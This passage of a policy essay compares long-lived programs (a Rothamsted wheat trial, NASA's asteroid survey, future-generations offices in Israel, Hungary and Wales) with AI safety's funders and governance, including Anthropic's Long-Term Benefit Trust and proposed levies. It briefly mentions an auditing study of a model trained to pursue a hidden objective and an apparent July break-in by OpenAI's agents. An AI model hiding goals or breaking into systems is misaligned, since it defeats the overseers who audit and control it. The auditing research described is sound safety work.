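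The managers have also changed the experiment. They introduced fallow years to control weeds in the 1920s and replaced the tall old wheat varieties with modern short ones in 1968, while leaving some strips under the same treatment. If the founder had forbidden such changes, the results might be of little use to farmers today.

The Broadbalk wheat experiment is cheap, since it needs only one field and a few staff, and it produces some useful results every year. Stopping for even a few years would leave a gap in the data that later funding could not fill. This makes it easier to defend than a large laboratory that has yet to produce anything. But Broadbalk is a famous case of survival, and because nobody has counted the Victorian experiments that ended when their founder died, it doesn't show how often such experiments last.

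### Searching for asteroids

In the 1990s Congress asked NASA to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer across, which are large enough to cause a global disaster. In 1998 NASA committed to doing so within ten years. It finished in 2010, according to SciTechDaily, about two years late.

In 2005, Congress had already set NASA a harder target, which was to find 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 meters across by 2020. Astronomers think there are about 25,000 of these, compared with fewer than 1,000 that are at least a kilometer across, and a 140-meter asteroid reflects only about a fiftieth as much light as one a kilometer across. NASA had found 24 percent of them by 2014 and 45 percent by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). At the 2024 rate of about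 400 discoveries a year, NASA would reach 90 percent in the early 2050s.

The search has never had much money. NASA's budget for it rose from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. In 2025 it was $41 million, about a quarter less than in 2014 after inflation. In May 2025 the planetary defense office had one full-time civil servant. The inspectors concluded that NASA hadn't funded the search enough to meet the 2020 deadline.

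Most of the remaining asteroids are easier to find from space, where a telescope can detect the heat of dark objects that reflect little sunlight. But the proposed telescope, NEO Surveyor, had to compete with projects such as the Mars rover for a place among NASA's missions, and it struggled because its main purpose was to protect people rather than answer a scientific question.

Missing the target helped the telescope win support. In 2020 the inspectors recommended that NASA ask Congress for the money to finish the survey. A 2022 law required NASA to make the telescope a priority and to report every year until the survey reached 90 percent. That November NASA committed to building the telescope, although a shortage of funds had already delayed the launch and raised the expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. NASA (2026) now plans to launch no earlier than September 2027. The telescope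 would then need 10 to 12 years to reach the target, about two decades late.

A vaguer goal would have given Congress less to hold NASA to. The inspectors contrast the 90 percent target with another of NASA's aims, to "increase NASA contributions to international cooperation", which has no number or date. NASA can't be shown to have missed that aim, so it never has to explain a failure. The 90 percent target helped NASA keep a small budget and eventually win a large project, but the money didn't come on time. The commitment to build the telescope came 17 years after the 2005 law.

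Public fear is another possible explanation. In February 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. But the search budget had already reached about $20 million in 2012, so the explosion can't account for the whole increase.

A target can also draw attention away from work it doesn't cover. Existing telescopes on the ground have found 97 percent of the known asteroids of this size, and they will have to track many of the newly found ones. One observatory needs to replace two old cameras. Many of the staff at another may soon retire, and the grants don't cover training their successors. NASA's projections show planetary defense spending falling sharply after 2027, once NASA has paid for most of the new telescope.

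### Offices for future generations

Flood and asteroid programs each protect people from one danger, but Israel, Hungary and Wales each created an official to speak for later generations on almost any subject.

| | Israel | Hungary | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent office | 2001–2006 | 2008–2011 | Since 2016 |
| Main powers | Comment on any bill, demand documents, ask for more time | Investigate complaints, challenge environmental damage, comment on bills | Advise public bodies, review them and make recommendations |
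| Size | Four professionals | About 35 staff | About 20 staff, £1.6 million a year |
| What happened | Parliament abolished it | Became a deputy post with fewer powers | Still at work |

**Israel.** Tommy Lapid proposed the Israeli office after little more than a year in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. His original bill would have created a separate public corporation and required ministers to consult it before issuing certain regulations. The governing coalition accepted only an advisory unit inside the Knesset. According to the Knesset Commission for Future Generations, the law gave the commissioner a five-year term, access to every bill and the right to attend committees. It also put his funding in the Knesset's own budget, so the members he criticized controlled that funding.

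The commissioner's most powerful tool was delay. Committees had to give him reasonable time to prepare an opinion, which gave him leverage over the budget because the Knesset has to dissolve if it doesn't pass one by a fixed date. The commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, and his deputy, Nira Lamay, describe one use of this power in Tremmel's *Handbook of Intergenerational Justice* (2006). The finance ministry wanted to postpone a law that would bring children with special needs into ordinary schools. A few days before the vote on the 2003 budget, Shoham let officials know he might ask for more time. The government dropped its plan, and the law went ahead.

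This is a clear example of the office changing a decision, although the account comes from the people who took the credit. It also suggests why some people opposed the office. Two bills to weaken or abolish it appeared soon after it opened. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset didn't replace him, and in 2010 it repealed the law. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) attributes this to the cost and to members' feeling that the commission had too much authority to interfere. One member objected that it was "depriving us of our role".

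Five Knesset members tried to revive Israel's commission for future generations with a bill, *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים* (2021). It would have established a commissioner with a single seven-year term and required every bill to include an explanation of its effect on future generations. That Knesset dissolved in 2022 without passing it.

**Hungary.** Hungary's office for future generations grew out of a campaign by an environmental group, Protect the Future, while Israel's commission began with one politician and no public campaign. The lack of a campaign may not explain the Israeli commission's short life, because Hungary's office also lost its independence. In 2008 parliament elected the lawyer Sándor Fülöp as Hungary's first ombudsman for future generations. He could investigate complaints, call on polluters to stop and comment on legislation.

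In 2010 a new Hungarian government won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution. From 2012 it merged the country's separate ombudsmen into a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. The person responsible for future generations became a deputy with a much smaller staff, who has to persuade the commissioner to open an investigation or go to the Constitutional Court. Fülöp resigned in 2012. The merger affected other ombudsmen too, so it wasn't simply a reaction to his work.

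The deputy can still take part in public arguments, and opposed a law that would have let people drill wells up to 80 meters deep without a permit. The president, rather than the deputy, challenged the law in the Constitutional Court, which struck it down in 2018, partly because of the danger to future water supplies.

Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to consider people's long-term needs. The commissioner it created can advise these bodies and review what they do, but can't block their decisions. Hungary's Commissioner for Fundamental Rights says the Welsh commissioner's office has about 20 staff, some on loan from other public bodies. The office's budget is £1.6 million a year, while the public sector it is supposed to influence spends almost £30 billion, nearly 19,000 times as much.

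The Welsh government credits the commissioner with some changes. In *WQ98173* (2026), a written answer in the Welsh parliament (Senedd), a minister calls the commissioner's reviews a leading factor in a 2023 law on socially responsible purchasing. The commissioner's influence is less clear in the best-known case, the first minister's 2019 rejection of a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport. The commissioner had opposed the motorway, but the first minister cited its cost and the damage to wetlands, and he might have rejected it without the commissioner's opposition.

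The law's wider effects are modest. *Fit for the Future?* (Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee, 2026), based on evidence the Welsh parliament's committee took over most of a year, found good practice in places but no change across the whole system. Witnesses complained that public bodies treated the law as a formality, and nobody has used it successfully to challenge a decision in court. The committee wants the next government to consider letting the commissioner start such cases.

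The committee also worried about the commissioner's independence. Ministers appoint and fund the commissioner, who reviews their work, and accounting rules stop the office from saving money for future reviews. Members recommended that parliament take over the appointment and funding. That would help against a hostile minister, but Israel's commissioner answered to parliament, and parliament abolished the post.

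The Welsh office has nevertheless outlasted the other two. *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, describes the office's plans for working with a new government, ten years after the post began. Wales may have been friendlier to the idea, but governments also find it easier to tolerate an adviser than an official who can delay the budget.

In *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, González-Ricoy distinguishes between taking a decision away from elected politicians and binding them to rules that are hard to break. The Welsh commissioner does neither, and the role does not closely resemble that of the spokespeople in the Kochi laboratory experiments, who helped make the decision.

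### What the lasting programs shared

The Dutch programme combines a legal standard, its own funding sources, regular reviews, an old institution, a remembered disaster and benefits to the people who pay. This combination makes it a poor guide to which feature matters most, and each has failed elsewhere.

A numerical target is useful only while politicians are willing to be embarrassed by missing it. In 2010 Britain passed a law requiring the government to reduce relative child poverty below 10 percent by 2020. The government was clearly going to miss the target, and parliament repealed it in 2016. Congress left the asteroid target in place after 2020, perhaps because finding asteroids is popular and cheap.

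A separate source of money helped the Dutch water authorities and Rothamsted, but it wasn't enough for the US Nuclear Waste Fund. Regular reviews haven't been enough in Wales. The auditor general and the commissioner both published major reports in 2020 and 2025, but the Senedd committee found that the confusing structure of local partnerships had hardly changed since an inquiry in 2021.

An established institution can decay while its funders assume it will always be there. The radio telescope at Arecibo in Puerto Rico opened in 1963 and became one of the best instruments for studying asteroids by radar. It collapsed in December 2020, and the NASA Office of Inspector General attributes the collapse to a lack of maintenance, inspection and repair.

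After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, Congress approved a system of levees and floodwalls within weeks, and engineers expected to finish it in 13 years. The residents who would benefit were already alive and had seen the danger, but most of the money had to come from taxpayers elsewhere, and Congress had to vote on it every year. The system was still incomplete 40 years later, when Hurricane Katrina broke through it and flooded about 80 percent of the city.

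## Do AI safety's funders and institutions have what lasting ones had?

Coefficient Giving, AI safety's largest funder, began in 2011, Anthropic in 2021 and Britain's AI Security Institute in 2023. These organizations are too young for their survival to prove much, but outsiders can check whether they have features that helped older programs last:

- Rules that bind every major actor, so that a company or country that invests doesn't lose out to one that doesn't.
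- Protected money, which successors can't easily spend on something else.
- Benefits to people now alive, who can vote for the spending or pay for it themselves.
- Measurable progress, so that outsiders notice when the work falls behind.
- Overlapping staff, so that newcomers learn from the people who did the work before them.

A program can have several of these and still fail, as the US Nuclear Waste Fund did with its money intact.

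AI safety research does well on one condition, benefiting people alive today, because on current forecasts they would bear most of the loss from a catastrophe. Research that would pay off only after 2050 does much less well on this condition. The table covers the other four.

| Arrangement | Binds all major actors? | Protected money? | Measurable progress? | Overlapping staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
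| Coefficient Giving | No | No, most comes from one couple | Little | Yes |
| Donors expected from AI listings | No | No, and much of it is in AI shares | None yet | Few so far |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No, only one company | It chooses directors, not budgets | None | Half the trustees joined since June 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | No | A large stake, but in one company | Little | A small, new team |
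| UK AI Security Institute | No | A plan until 2030, but no law | Some | Yes, if it can keep them |
| Its US counterpart | No | No | Some | Weak |
| Three US bills | Yes, within the US | No | Possibly | Too early to tell |

Progress is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the ways an AI system can be misaligned, whereas astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they have yet to find. One possible measure is how often auditors find deliberately planted flaws. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, failed. A government could set a target for tests like this, though a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

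### Money that depends on AI share prices

According to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before. Over $200 million came from donors other than Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, so the couple still supplied roughly four-fifths. In remarks published by Stanford PACS, Tuna said the couple were approaching a "spend-down rate". A foundation that spends down gives away all its capital over time, instead of funding grants only from the returns.

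Spending down makes sense for donors who expect the danger to come soon, but a research program with a 30-year horizon will eventually need another funder. Coefficient has been looking for more donors. Its know-how is likely to outlast any one donor. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, has worked there for more than a decade, and the OpenAI Foundation hired one of his colleagues to lead its work on disease.

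Far more money may be on the way. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that new philanthropic assets would reach $370 billion, mainly from the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Berger said in a September interview that if donors spend 10 percent of their assets a year, they will give roughly $40 billion annually (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). That would still be less than a tenth of all American philanthropy.

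The $40 billion covers every cause, including malaria and museums. If 5 percent of it went to AI safety, the field would get about $2 billion a year, slightly more than philanthropists expect to give it in 2026. Berger said Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much of the new money it would handle, because each donor will decide individually.

Giving at that rate would also decline. If the assets earned 5 percent a year and donors gave away 10 percent, $370 billion would shrink to about $210 billion in ten years, and annual giving would fall from $37 billion to $21 billion. Norway spends about 3 percent of its oil fund a year so that the fund can last.

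A fall in AI share prices could cut giving much faster. A donor who holds $10 billion in Anthropic shares and gives away 10 percent a year gives $1 billion. If the share price drops by 60 percent, that falls to $400 million. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November.

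How much harm this does depends on why the shares fall. If they fall because AI improves more slowly than investors hoped, safety research loses money just as it becomes less urgent, so the loss does little damage. If they fall because a Chinese company overtakes Anthropic and OpenAI, the money disappears while the danger remains. An AI disaster could be worse still, because it might wipe out much of the companies' value in the same month that governments started asking researchers for answers.

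Donors can remove most of this risk by selling AI shares early and buying other assets, much as Norway turned oil income into shares in thousands of companies. They would give up further gains if AI boomed, which is probably why many won't sell. Multi-year grants also help, since a laboratory with three years of money in the bank can survive a crash. Neither remedy resolves the conflict of interest, because a donor who still owns Anthropic shares may be paying for research that could delay Anthropic's next model.

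More money may not produce much more research, either. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* describes a July debate between Berger and the political theorist Rob Reich about how donors will spend the windfall. The questions included whether there are enough talented people to use the money and what the windfall means for democracy.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most elaborate attempt by an AI company to keep its purpose as its owners change. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October for its proposed listing, the Trust has a special share that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees hold no equity in the company (Anthropic, 2026), so a higher share price doesn't make them richer.

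The seven co-founders will own another special share through a joint company, with 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that new stock can't dilute this voting power. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three founders have belonged to the joint company for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiration date.

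Public shareholders therefore have almost no way to make Anthropic cut its safety research. The Trust has less protection against people inside the company. It fills four of the board's seven seats, and the founders can elect the other three directors, so the Trust would lose its majority if it lost control of one seat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, says that this could happen with one of the four. If the Trust names a new person to that seat, or removes its holder without accusing them of misconduct, a board committee can refuse and let Anthropic's employees decide who holds the seat.

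A vacancy can have the same effect. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that one of the Trust's four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors on each side, and the charter then in force gave the chief executive the casting vote. The Trust could have regained its majority at any time by filling the seat.

The rules for changing the Trust itself are harder to assess. According to loops, the charter before the listing let shareholders convert the Trust's special share into ordinary stock only with the Trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shares. But the Trust also operates under a separate agreement, which was not public in early October. loops presumes that this agreement includes a way to dissolve the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule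 the Trust. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely and the Trust to take over only when enough of them have left.

Requiring employees to agree is a real obstacle. Some joined Anthropic for its mission, and about half take part in its donation program. But most presumably own shares, so they would also lose money if the company gave up revenue for safety.

Anthropic has also planned for the period after its founders leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then split into three groups that serve three-year terms, staggered like those of the US Senate. With seven seats, the groups would have two or three members each, and at least four directors would stay on after any election. This resembles Cremer's organization, in which members overlap and those who remain can pass on what they know.

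The trustees overlap less. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was joining, but he wasn't among the four trustees Lichtenberg listed in October. Two of those four, the economist Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, had joined since June. The other two run a global health organization and a national security think tank. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety among the kinds of expertise trustees bring, but Mowshowitz thinks the Trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

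Even a trust with perfect continuity couldn't guarantee a research budget. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing gives trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can choose directors who care about research that takes twenty years and dismiss directors who don't, but the directors and executives decide what to spend. The Trust also can't bind Anthropic's rivals. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

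### The shares that Anthropic and its founders have pledged

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company, which they can do without losing any control. Lichtenberg puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each. KSL expects a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which would make the seven pledges worth about $120 billion in total. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention a date or a cause, so the pledges can't be counted as money for AI safety.

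In October the company also put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation, into a new Public Benefit Fund. According to the filing, quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), the board may contribute up to another 2 percent each time the share price holds 50 percent above the previous milestone, so the next milestones would be 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 times the listing price. If the price falls, the fund keeps its shares, but they are worth less.

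The fund is the size of an endowment but lacks an endowment's protection. Anthropic owns it outright. Until the board approves a governance structure, it decides what the fund pays out and may sell the shares or give them away. Safety research also isn't the fund's main purpose. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company does such research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. It gives helping workers harmed by AI as an example of what the fund might do.

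That division is reasonable for research that improves Anthropic's products, but it leaves a gap for research that mainly benefits other companies or later generations. A public benefit fund would be well suited to support that research.

### The OpenAI Foundation

When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received a stake of about 26 percent in the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. The foundation plans to give away about $1 billion in 2026 across all its programs. That is less than 1 percent of the stake's 2025 value, so the foundation could keep giving at this rate for a very long time.

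But the whole endowment depends on one company. The foundation could reduce this risk by selling shares, though that would reduce its influence over OpenAI. It also has a conflict of interest, since research that led regulators to delay an OpenAI model would lower the value of the endowment that funded the research. An OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs the team that makes the foundation's AI safety grants. Publishing a list of those grants would at least let outsiders check whether the foundation funds researchers who criticize OpenAI.

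### Public institutes after a change of government

Britain's AI Security Institute has survived one change of government. Rishi Sunak's Conservatives set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 Labour renamed it and told it to concentrate on security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons rather than bias and freedom of speech.

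Ministers created the institute inside a government department without an act of parliament, so closing it wouldn't require repealing one. Its budget plan extends past the next general election, which is due by August 2029, but a new government could change it, as British governments often do with their predecessors' spending plans.

The American institute changed more. The Biden administration set it up in late 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked the executive order at the center of Biden's AI policy. That June, his commerce secretary renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new priorities included protecting national security, assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign rules that burden American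 companies.

So far, new governments have redirected these institutes rather than abolished them. That may be good enough for testing next month's models, but it's a bigger problem for a ten-year research project, which can lose its funding when ministers change the institute's priorities, even if the total budget stays the same. Berger told Smith that government institutes have also struggled to keep staff. If their experts leave for AI companies every two years, a stable budget will do little to preserve the experts' knowledge.

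### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate advanced AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article on the news site Transformer, compares them. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Likely effect on research |
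|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards | More evaluation |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before an advanced model's release | Companies pay for evidence that a model is safe |
| SAFE AI Act | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for unintended harm | More evaluation, and more work to prevent accidents |

The bills would come closer than anything else in the first table to binding all major actors, at least those that operate in the United States. A regulator created by law would also be harder to redirect than the current institute. But the bills' main provisions concern testing, approval and liability, and none reserves money for research. The regulator would depend on annual votes unless Congress gave it a permanent source of income.

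Companies would probably respond by spending more on safety research that helps them win approval or avoid lawsuits soon. Interpretability research might benefit if regulators accepted its findings as evidence. A theoretical project that might be useful in 2045 would gain very little, since it can't help a company get a model approved next spring.

### A levy on AI revenue or computing power

A levy on AI companies' revenue would make safety research a normal cost for the whole industry, as the fee on nuclear electricity did for waste disposal. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that rate, a 1 percent levy would raise about $670 million a year from Anthropic alone, several times the budget of Britain's institute. Revenue usually falls less abruptly than share prices.

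The government could instead tax computing power, which would reach companies that train powerful models but don't yet sell them. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so a 0.25 percent tax would raise $2 billion over the life of those contracts. The tax would also apply to safety experiments, and exempting them would give companies a reason to describe ordinary training as safety work.

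Some companies might move abroad to avoid a levy. Governments can limit this by taxing sales based on where the customer is, as sales taxes often do, but a charge on computing power is easier to avoid because data centers can serve customers from another country.

Capture by industry is harder to prevent, because companies that pay for research will want to influence it. American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 toward the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates goals such as review deadlines with the industry. AI companies with similar influence over safety research might ask for research that makes their products more reliable and oppose research that could show a product shouldn't be released.

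An AI levy would be less vulnerable if it had no renewal date and companies had no seats on the board that ran it. The drug law also has a safeguard worth copying. The agency can use the fees only if Congress keeps its own spending on drug reviews above a minimum, which makes it harder for legislators to replace public money with the fees. The board would also need permanent authority to spend what the levy collects, or the levy could fail as the Nuclear Waste Fund did.

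### An endowment

An endowment that spends 3 percent a year must hold about 33 times its annual budget. Britain's institute would need £2 billion to replace its £60 million a year, and replacing all of 2026's philanthropic giving to AI safety would take about $62 billion. Anthropic's new fund is larger on paper, at $75 billion. If Anthropic put the fund into an independent trust for safety research, and the trust sold the shares at that price and invested in other assets, it could pay out $2.25 billion a year.

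An endowment would protect researchers' funding from elections and bad years for AI companies, but it may release the money too slowly. If it spent 3 percent of its initial value each year, it would spend only 30 percent in ten years. If powerful AI arrived at the end of that decade, most of the money would still be unspent. The founders could let the trustees spend more, for example 20 percent a year, once AI systems passed an agreed test, but the timing would then depend on a test written years earlier.

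The founders might also choose the wrong research. Some of the main alignment researchers of 2014 worked on the mathematics of idealized agents, before anyone had built a large language model. An endowment restricted to that subject couldn't fund most of today's safety research. The subject might still turn out to be the right choice, but the trustees couldn't switch to another if it didn't.

A deed that specifies the goal but not the method avoids this, and Rothamsted's managers kept their experiment useful by changing its crops. But a broad deed brings back the danger of capture. Trustees who are allowed to fund anything that makes AI "safe" could subsidize the donor's product development, especially if the donor appoints them.

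### A minimum share of computing power

A law could require every large developer to devote a share of its computing power, such as 10 percent, to safety research. Unlike a voluntary promise, this wouldn't put a careful company at a disadvantage against rivals under the same law. Ten percent of Anthropic's roughly $800 billion in commitments would be about $80 billion, or 43 times what philanthropists expect to give the whole field in 2026. But Gan's model suggests that the effect on risk would be limited if companies kept racing.

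Companies could also meet the requirement without doing anything new. Suppose a company uses 4 percent of its computing power to study misalignment and 8 percent to make its chatbot follow instructions more reliably. If the law counts both, the company already exceeds the minimum. If it counts only the 4 percent, officials have to decide thousands of borderline cases that the companies' engineers will understand better. The evaluators whom the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies could inspect the records, but they would still need a definition of what counts.

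A rule about computing power also favors research that uses a lot of it. A company would get credit for running a million automated tests and almost none for paying five mathematicians to work out what the tests should measure. Legislators could count salaries as well, which would make the rule fairer to theorists but harder to audit.

Companies could also be allowed to meet part of the requirement by giving computing time to outside researchers, who could confirm that they received it. The company then wouldn't decide what counts as safety. The researchers would also need access to the company's most advanced models, since the results of many experiments on older models may not apply to the most dangerous systems.
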